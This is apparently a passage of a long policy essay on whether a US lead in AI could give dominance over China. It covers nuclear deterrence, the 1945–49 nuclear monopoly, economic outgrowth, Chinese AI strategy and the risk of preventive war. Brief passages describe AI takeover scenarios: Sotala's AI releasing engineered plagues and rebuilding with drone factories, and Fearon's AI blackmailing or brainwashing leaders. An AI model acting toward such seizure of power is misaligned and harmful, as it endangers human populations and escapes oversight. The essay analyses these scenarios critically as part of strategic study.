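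In the levelling-off case, Chinese models would probably match the best American ones within a year of the plateau, judging by the present gaps. The compute lead would last longer. It would no longer produce better models, but it would determine how many copies a country could run, and for how many users. Lower Chinese prices would reduce that advantage. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. A plateau would also give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. Dan Wang, whose letter the Lowy Institute quotes, warns that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power and gets its companies to use AI.

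A lead of a few months has proved useful for at least one kind of work, searching software for flaws. Thousands of people can share that task, and they can tell when they have succeeded. Learning to control a system more capable than its developers has neither advantage, which is partly why Amodei wants an extra year or two. Even for software flaws, four to seven months does little for a hospital or water company that takes a year to install an update.

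## What an AI lead is worth against a nuclear-armed rival

The months that helped Mozilla repair Firefox did not give the United States any power over China. China has a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. To dominate China, the United States would need AI to remove that capability, or to make the United States so strong in other ways that China's warheads no longer gave it much protection.

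### Why warheads are hard to outweigh

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can do either. He makes his case in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He uses "AGI" for everything from present models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to hold however far AI advances.

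He uses "the nuclear revolution" to mean more than bigger explosions. As the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s, nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, its economy and its alliances. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons or concede much else.

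Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on who cares more as on who is stronger. An AI-driven economic boom or a highly capable drone army would not change that.

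He concludes that AI could undo the nuclear revolution only by disarming a nuclear power in a single strike or stopping practically every warhead it launched, and that neither is likely. A lot depends on whether he is right. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate".

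### Finding every launcher

A disarming strike would have to destroy an enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and silos at nearly the same moment, and only the silos are easy to find. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most concrete account of how AI might help. Radar satellites can detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and could also look for mobile launchers. Satellites with lasers might spot even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres if the weather is clear. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to trail it. With accurate enough missiles, the attacker could use small warheads. Pimpale thinks the strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for a government to consider.

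Each part of this is plausible, but all of it has to work at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops nine out of ten of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90 per cent.

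*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for whether such odds are good enough. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory, *V*, is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the attack. If retaliation would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, and the attack itself costs little, *π* has to be above 99 per cent. A 90 per cent chance falls well short. The paper goes on to treat the AGI race as a different case, in which the leader dominates in every field and need not fear a second strike. That is the very assumption Fearon disputes, and without it the formula applies to a country with superintelligence too.

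The calculation is also too favorable to the attacker, because it treats each failure as independent. One flaw in the tracking software, or one convincing type of decoy, could save dozens of launchers at once. Nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate how likely the operation was to succeed. He draws on RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be a computation no machine could finish, and that a defender can always make it harder by adding decoys. Submarines could also move to places where hunters can't follow, such as China's Lake Qinghai. Rendall and colleagues, who worry more about AI than Fearon does, note that AI could make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

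The attacker may be able to move faster than the defender can respond, though. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly speeds up science, a country might not be able to adapt its deterrent as fast as a rival finds ways to defeat it. But the attacker also needs time to build satellites and drones in large numbers, and the defender can scatter launchers and put out decoys much sooner than it can design a new submarine.

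### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence has usually cost the defender more than the missiles cost the attacker. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, mostly by doing the work of engineers and administrators. In this example, an interceptor costing $100,000 would reverse the ratio.

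Pimpale's own cost figures don't quite support a fall in price from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold fall would only bring the two prices level. The figures come from two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become at least two-thirds cheaper. Pimpale says that much of the price of components is really engineering and testing, and gives the example of a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 and contains a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He may be right about that device, but most of the tenfold fall is still unexplained.

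He also assumes that the follower's costs don't fall. A country whose AI was six months behind would presumably get most of the same savings on its missiles and decoys. The cost ratio shifts against the country trying to preserve its deterrent only if the AI gap is large and lasts long enough for the leader to build tens of thousands of interceptors and put them in orbit.

Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon points out that Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A country facing near-perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as people smuggle drugs, or release undersea drones near the enemy's ports. Ukraine got attack drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. These countermeasures would still deter,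 but they are frightening because warheads hidden in foreign cities would be harder to guard and easier to misuse.

### Cutting the command links

A cheaper way to disarm a country would be to stop its orders from getting through. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, and a superhuman hacker might do it with software alone. The hacker would have to get into networks kept physically separate from all others, stay unnoticed, and disable everything important at the right moment.

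Fearon also argues that a country that lost its communications would eventually restore them, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. As defenses, he suggests stricter network isolation, strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Submarines and mobile launchers still need to receive some kind of signal, which an attacker could exploit, and he says he doesn't know how much that matters.

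Pimpale, who is far more worried about deterrence, also thinks an outright hack of early-warning systems is unlikely, but he expects AI to find flaws that could confuse or delay a warning. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, so a short delay could be enough for an attacker to destroy missiles in their silos before they launch. The delay would not help much against submarines already at sea.

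A cyberattack is the one way of disarming a nuclear-armed rival for which a modest AI lead might be enough. The attacker needs one set of flaws that the other side hasn't found, and it doesn't need factories. But it can't test the attack without revealing it, and the target may fix the flaws by accident in a routine update. If the attack failed, the leading country would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

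### Weapons nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing relies on AI inventing new weapons faster than anyone can respond. Fearon replies that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and many small decisions by people who disagree with each other. He also argues that a new weapon changes little unless it stops retaliation. Even if drones could defeat China's army in a week, China could still destroy American cities.

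Fearon considers exceptions in which an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who control its nuclear weapons. He writes that he is "not sure what could be done in that case", but he regards this as fanciful. He also thinks that if someone had such a power, nuclear weapons might not be among the five most important problems.

He calls arguments that give AI any power consistent with physics "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For every defence, someone can imagine an AI that gets past it, so he tries to set out what no AI could do, however clever. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss. It could not reliably predict events that depend on countless small interactions, such as whether two countries will be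 at war in some future year. It also could not make large organisations change their habits simply by having a good idea.

Fearon also argues that if superintelligence would have unlimited powers, no system of accountability could make it safe in the hands of any government, including one's own. The rational policy would then be to stop everyone from building it rather than to race.

Other scholars think Fearon is too confident. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". People asking whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Rendall and colleagues object in particular to Fearon's doubt that anyone can usefully define something beyond human conception. They say something can be hard to conceive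 of and still be likely. Before modern medicine, people would have found viruses hard to imagine, but biological warfare is now a real danger.

This is a fair warning against treating Fearon's list of limits as complete. His conclusion that AI "will not" repeal the nuclear revolution is stronger than his argument, most of which shows only that repeal is unlikely. But some of his reasons don't depend on imagining the attacker's method. The defender needs only a few warheads to survive somewhere, and a bomb hidden in a lake still works even if its owner doesn't understand the AI searching for it. The gorilla analogy fits a contest between a country with superintelligence and a country with no AI, but China would have its own AI, only some months behind unless progress compounds.

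Uncertainty about what a superintelligence could do doesn't help the case for racing much, because if nobody can predict what it could do to China's submarines, there is also no assurance that its owners could control it.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It had the kind of lead that advocates of an AI race hope for, and the Soviet Union could not strike back at American cities. According to later government figures, the United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949.

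The Soviet Union conceded very little while only the United States had the bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945, but they conceded nothing important. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, kept its hold on Eastern Europe and backed the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade the next May, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

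The monopoly may still have done some good. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the airlift's planes or move into Western Europe, but nobody can tell how much of that restraint came from fear of the bomb. Soviet troops also left northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure, and historians disagree about whether the bomb had anything to do with it.

The United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly partly because, for most of that period, its scientific lead gave it little usable military power. It had only about thirty bombers able to deliver the bombs, and each bomb took a crew of dozens about two days to assemble. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the existing plan to attack 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.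 Truman also did not want to kill millions of people over the government of Poland.

The monopoly was also shorter than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. They tested one the following month, using a design that spies had helped them copy from the American bomb.

An AI monopoly could be more useful than the American nuclear monopoly was. Data centres could run thousands of copies of a new AI as soon as it existed, so the delay between invention and use might be shorter. The AI could also offer ways to hurt a rival without destroying its cities, which a president would be more willing to use. And it could help sabotage the rival's own AI project, whereas the United States did not seriously try to stop the Soviet nuclear programme by force in the 1940s. But China is in a much stronger position than Stalin was. Outside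 estimates gave it about 600 warheads in 2025, while Stalin had none until the American monopoly ended.

### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

The more alarming possibilities discussed so far require a very large gap in AI, of the kind that compounding would produce. Two writers suggest that a smaller gap might be enough.

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI could take over the world without being superhuman at everything. It would need to be better at one kind of attack than people are at defending against it, and good enough at production and logistics to rebuild afterwards. He gives the example of an AI that releases engineered plagues and uses drone factories to replace the people it has killed. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that defenders must succeed every time and an attacker only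 once.

Sotala is writing about an AI acting for itself, but a government that released a plague would see it spread to its own citizens, which Sotala gives as a reason nations avoid such weapons. Schneier's rule also reverses in a nuclear first strike, where the attacker has to destroy every launcher and the defender needs only one left. So the argument is better evidence that a moderately capable AI could be catastrophic than that it could make its owner dominant.

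The other suggestion is that a country could outgrow all the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, and the largest economy would grow fastest.

Take two trading blocs that don't trade with each other or copy each other, one with 60 per cent of world output and one with 40. In Forethought's model each bloc's output is

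*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the pace. If *k* is such that the larger bloc's output would become infinite in year 10, it is twice the size of the smaller one after five years, six times the size after nine, and about 50 times the size shortly before the formula breaks down. The starting advantage was one and a half.

So this route does involve compounding, but in the economy and not necessarily in AI. Even if AI stopped improving once it could do every job, robots could go on building robots. A plateau in AI would protect the follower from this only if it came before AI could do every job.

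Forethought identifies several conditions:

- The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. If AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, Forethought thinks it could reach about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together are already above half.
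- It must accept the cost of doing without its rivals' goods, at least for a while.
- It must stop its technology from spreading, which Forethought considers the hardest part.

The last condition is difficult because the leader would get rich by selling AI abroad. American AI might direct German factory workers in building better robots, which would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for that business, their German customers might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid American companies from making many profitable sales. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends the current chip controls and outgrows the authoritarian countries. It also considers a single company doing this alone, which it calls unlikely but strikingly plausible.

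Even then, the lead would fade once technology reached its limits and the followers caught up. Forethought sees one way a country could make its lead permanent, which is to seize the resources of the solar system while it was ahead. Those resources far exceed what is available on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy.

The article deliberately leaves out war, and therefore nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that a China with 2 per cent of world output could still protect itself, as North Korea does. But a much richer country could pay for ways to overcome that deterrent. With 50 times its rival's output, it could spend ten dollars on missile defence for every dollar its rival spent on missiles, and use only a fifth of its income even if the rival put everything into missiles. More spending would not solve the problem of a smuggled bomb. Accumulating that wealth would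 also take years, and the rival would see it happening and have good reason to object.

A weaker kind of dominance needs none of this. North Korea's warheads have kept its rulers in power but have not made the country rich or given it much say in how the rest of the world runs. If the United States set the terms of trade and won every dispute that China didn't think worth a nuclear war, many advocates of racing would count that as winning. Fearon's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that American leaders would have to guess correctly which disputes those were, and a wrong guess over Taiwan could lead to nuclear war.

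### If AI levels off

A lead has some value even if AI stops well short of superintelligence, mostly where national survival isn't at stake. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, which made early use of drones and took Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Better targeting might help China disable American ships and bases early in an attack on Taiwan. Or it might help Taiwan instead. Fearon guesses that the technology will favour the defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can detect them.

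A country with better AI could for a time read and interfere with its rival's military networks and clear intruders out of its own. Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run, although he doesn't know whether it is realistic. If both sides had similar tools, neither could be sure its equipment would work in a conflict, which might make both more reluctant to start one.

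A short lead would probably have its most lasting benefits in intelligence. A rival can fix a security hole, but it can't take back documents already copied through it. Better models would also let an agency search material it collected years ago. Even these gains are partly temporary, since a rival that catches up can steal and search American files too, and the American archive of intercepted messages is only as secure as the network that stores it.

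The economic gains from a lead are hard to measure, but a hypothetical example can illustrate them. If AI adds 1 per cent a year to a country's output for ten years and then nothing more, a six-month lead in using it will make the country about half a per cent richer than it would otherwise be. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is about $150 billion a year. The gain disappears when the follower reaches the same plateau. It also depends on being ahead in using AI, and the country with the best models may not be.

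Exports bring in money that can pay for research, and early sales can shape standards. A hospital or ministry that has built its records system around one country's AI will be reluctant to replace it, so the supplier may keep the customer after losing the lead. Customers are less tied to the models themselves, because a business can often switch models with little more than some testing, and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. Competitors can also study any model or robot sold abroad.

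Military production could be the more durable advantage. Fearon suspects that the most important military benefit of AI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry much more efficient. That would mean rewriting procurement rules, retraining workers and overruling people who like things as they are. He expects the result to depend more on how well a country governs itself than on whose AI is better.

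## Is China running the same race?

A modest AI lead would help a country mainly through its use of AI in factories, armies and intelligence agencies. If China's leaders see AI that way, they will treat it as one more industry to master. But if they expect superintelligence to decide the contest between the great powers, they have reason to put chips, money and researchers into building it first.

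If China is racing and the United States slows down, China may take the lead, but if China isn't racing, an American crash programme may convince it to start. Katzke and Futerman's case for holding back depends on how likely China is to hold back too. China's present behaviour is some evidence about that, though even if it isn't racing now, it could start when it saw the United States stop.

### Signs of a sprint

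The best evidence for a sprint comes from Chinese companies. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked of pursuing AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's plans matter because GLM-5.3 showed that its models are not far behind the best American ones.

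He has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they are probably not trying to build superintelligence. But a company that built a self-training model would be in the race even if its managers hadn't expected to be.

The government has been vaguer. In the Five-Year Plan it published in March 2026, it promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials may have meant a versatile tool rather than a mind that outdoes people at everything.

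Beijing has also rejected American calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees the calls as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Both remarks appear in the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

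China's opposition to a freeze is weak evidence that it is sprinting toward superintelligence. A country six months behind has a reason to oppose any freeze that would keep it there, even if it only wants better factory robots.

### The plan Beijing published

China's cabinet, the State Council, gave the fullest account of what the government wants from AI in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". The State Council wants AI used in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and it expects a fully "smart" economy and society by 2035.

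The targets are looser than they sound. Smart devices include cars, phones, computers, household appliances and wearables, and the State Council did not specify what the percentages are of. If nearly everyone had a phone with an AI assistant, officials could probably declare success. Still, the direction is clear. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialised models for every industrial sector.

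AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. But a secret project probably wouldn't appear in an industrial plan, just as the American government didn't announce the atomic bomb in its wartime production plans. The State Council also backs several things that a sprint to superintelligence would need, including better AI chips, very large computing clusters and AI that speeds up scientific discovery, though all of these have ordinary uses too.

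A sprint would also compete with AI Plus for chips. Colin Kahl estimates that American firms have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. If five American companies split the American total equally, a single Chinese laboratory with all of China's chips would still have less compute than each of them, and China would have no chips left to run AI in cars, phones and factories. A secret programme large enough to be useful would therefore cause a visible shortage elsewhere, unless China had many more chips than outsiders think.

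### Unwilling or unable

Chinese companies have much less money for AI than American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese companies at about $20 billion. Such comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because valuations don't measure how much companies can spend, and Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their large existing businesses.

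Small budgets are better evidence of what Chinese companies can afford than of what China wants. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, thinks China has fallen behind unintentionally. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of top labs complain openly about their lack of compute. Some have said they may never catch up.

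American policy accounts for part of that shortage. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how chip controls made building AI in China more costly and uncertain, and how developers responded with models that need less compute. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on scale would make no sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and little capital. Spreading AI through industry suits China's resources, which include factories, specialised data and many mid-level engineers.

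Some Chinese scientists also doubt that scale is the way to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. People who hold that view would fund robots before ever larger language models.

Whether China is unwilling or unable to race for the lead matters for policy. If only a lack of chips holds China back, selling it more could let it compete for the lead, which is a strong argument for export controls. If Chinese leaders prefer to focus on adoption, extra chips would mostly go into serving customers. How buyers use the H200 chips that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell could be a rough test, if anyone outside China can find out.

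Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They doubt that the American government has consistently raced either, since it keeps loosening its controls on chips. Their judgement of China is reasonable for its government but fits Zhipu less well, and the word "yet" allows that China's position could change.

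### What Chinese leaders say about the danger

The United States and China held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought they were less preoccupied with AGI than the Americans, so loss of control seemed abstract to them.

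Chinese statements have since become much more serious. In June 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control", and a month later he called on countries to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that he repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

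These warnings could be a sign that China is racing. The indifference in Geneva was bad for safety, but it was also fairly reassuring evidence that China was not sprinting, because a government that thinks superintelligence is fanciful has no reason to hurry towards it. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear one and to want to be first. American companies have warned of catastrophe while racing for years.

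The Chinese expert Gao Wen would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and leave the rest of AI alone. Gong Ke, another Chinese expert, wants mandatory incident reporting and compares AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. Gao's threshold is close to the one Katzke and Futerman propose. It would also constrain China little at present, because Chinese companies are not the closest to crossing it.

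Xi has offered developing countries help with AI and praised open-source models. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said in July, in a speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This is good diplomacy for a country whose open-weight models are cheap and popular. It also suggests that China is competing hard in the race David Sacks described, over whose technology the world will use. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races rather than one.

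China can be a dangerous military rival even if it doesn't want superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

### Who promoted the story of a race

If the evidence for a Chinese sprint is so mixed, it is worth asking why so many Americans are sure of it. *When the chips are down*, a paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race with China to get policies they wanted. One of the co-authors wrote Transformer's article, which draws on the paper and gives many examples:

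- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in fields such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was testifying about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal.
- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

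Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that a proposal goes through once its backers "attach the word China" to it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

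A self-serving story can still be true, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. The companies also use the same story to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic citing China in favour of chip controls and Nvidia citing it against them.

People who say China is not racing may have interests too. Remler and others suspect that Beijing will plead weakness to win concessions, and the Los Angeles Times mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a bargain Washington came to regret. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy.

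The research should make people more sceptical of claims they can't check, such as Sam Altman's 2017 account of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". It gives them much less reason to doubt claims that anyone can check, such as the scores of Chinese models.

The belief that China is racing could also lead it to race. The AI Action Plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere. These examples show how American policy can weaken the Chinese officials and scholars who would argue against a sprint, though neither shows that Beijing has begun one in response.

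### Telling a sprint from fast following

A fast follower copies the leader to get good AI soon afterward for less money, while a sprinter will pay for experiments nobody has tried in order to get there first. These strategies would produce different evidence.

| Sign | Sprint | Fast following | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state gives most of them to one or two laboratories | Many companies and industries share them | No concerted move to centralise compute, according to Transformer |
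| Best models | Developers keep them private | Developers publish them or sell access | Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models |
| Methods | Expensive new approaches | Copying what works in America | The White House accuses Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale |
| Timing | Some capabilities appear first in China | Capabilities appear months later | Mostly three to eight months behind |

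The record fits fast following better, but some rows matter more than others. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that China is secretly sprinting. A secret sprinter would probably still publish an adoption plan like AI Plus, say with a 70 per cent chance, against 90 per cent for a country that isn't sprinting. Reading AI Plus should therefore lower the belief only to about 16 per cent. Now suppose outsiders would notice the state gathering chips in 60 per cent of real sprints, and would wrongly think they saw it in 5 per cent of other cases. Seeing no such move lowers the belief from 20 per cent to under 10, while seeing one raises it to 75. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why chips, buildings and electricity are better evidence than speeches.

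Following also works only while American companies release models that China can learn from. If they begin to keep their best models to themselves, Beijing will have to choose between falling behind and paying for a sprint of its own. Evidence that China was a fast follower in 2026 will be of limited use for predicting that choice.

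## Does racing invite sabotage or war?

If American companies keep their best models to themselves, China could also try to stop the American projects by force. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a preemptive attack responds to a strike the attacker believes is imminent. Karl Mueller, who studies war at the research organisation RAND, discusses attacks on AI projects in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models or the people who build them, using anything from hacking to assassination and missiles.

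### Why belief is enough

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that the American lead will prove decisive, and they count being dominated as a loss of 100. If they do nothing, their expected loss is 10. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the American project, it cuts that loss to 5. Attacking is therefore worthwhile, by their own reckoning, if its expected cost is less than 5. In general, they would attack if

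*C* < *b* × *s* × *L*,

where *C* is the expected cost of attacking (including retaliation), *b* is their belief that the lead will be decisive, *s* is the chance that the attack stops it and *L* is the loss if nobody does.

This calculation does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible. If AI is about to level off, an attack would prevent nothing, but leaders who don't know that would reach the same figure of 5 and run the same risk of war.

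A cost of 5 is a lot to accept. If Chinese leaders thought a war with the United States would be as bad as being dominated, they would tolerate almost a 5 per cent chance that their attack led to one. If they thought a nuclear war would be five times as bad, they would tolerate only a 1 per cent chance. But a secret hack with an expected cost of 0.1 would be worth trying if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of success. Mueller likewise argues that low-cost attacks are hard to deter by making them likely to fail.

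The leaders could also wait. Suppose attacking now would cause them losses of 4, for a net gain of 1. They expect to learn more within a year, with a one in five chance that they will then see a 50 per cent chance of the American lead being decisive, and otherwise they will see none and not need to attack. If they do see that danger, and an attack then has only a 30 per cent chance of working, it would save 15 and lose 4, a net gain of 11. Waiting therefore gains 2.2 on average, more than twice as much as attacking now. Attacking now is better only if they expect the chance of success to fall below 18 per cent, or the American lead to become decisive within the year. Fast self-improvement would make both more likely, so the compounding case is more dangerous even if the leaders' fear of losing is no greater.

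A plateau in AI progress would reduce the danger only once both governments recognised it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American crash programme gets ahead of China and keeps control of its AI, but the AI falls short of superintelligence and yields no new superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

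### What holds leaders back

Mueller says the AI race will cause a war only if AI gives leaders a reason to attack and they then decide that attacking is a good idea. He thinks people who worry about AI and war concentrate on the motive and neglect the decision. Many governments have hated one another over the past 80 years, but few have gone to war, and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. He and three colleagues titled a 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

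China may have little interest in attacking. If it is a fast follower, its progress depends on American laboratories, so it would do better to spy on them than to destroy them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could make good use of an AGI that belonged to a private company. American AI is spread over many sites and several companies, so crippling it with missiles would take a large attack on the American mainland, which would risk nuclear retaliation.

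The United States set a precedent for restraint in the early 1960s. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, even though it had an enormous nuclear advantage and good reason to believe that the Chinese bomb would work, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it would still be far stronger afterwards. A country that expected to lose its independence would have more reason to gamble. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war with a much stronger country in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel much the same.

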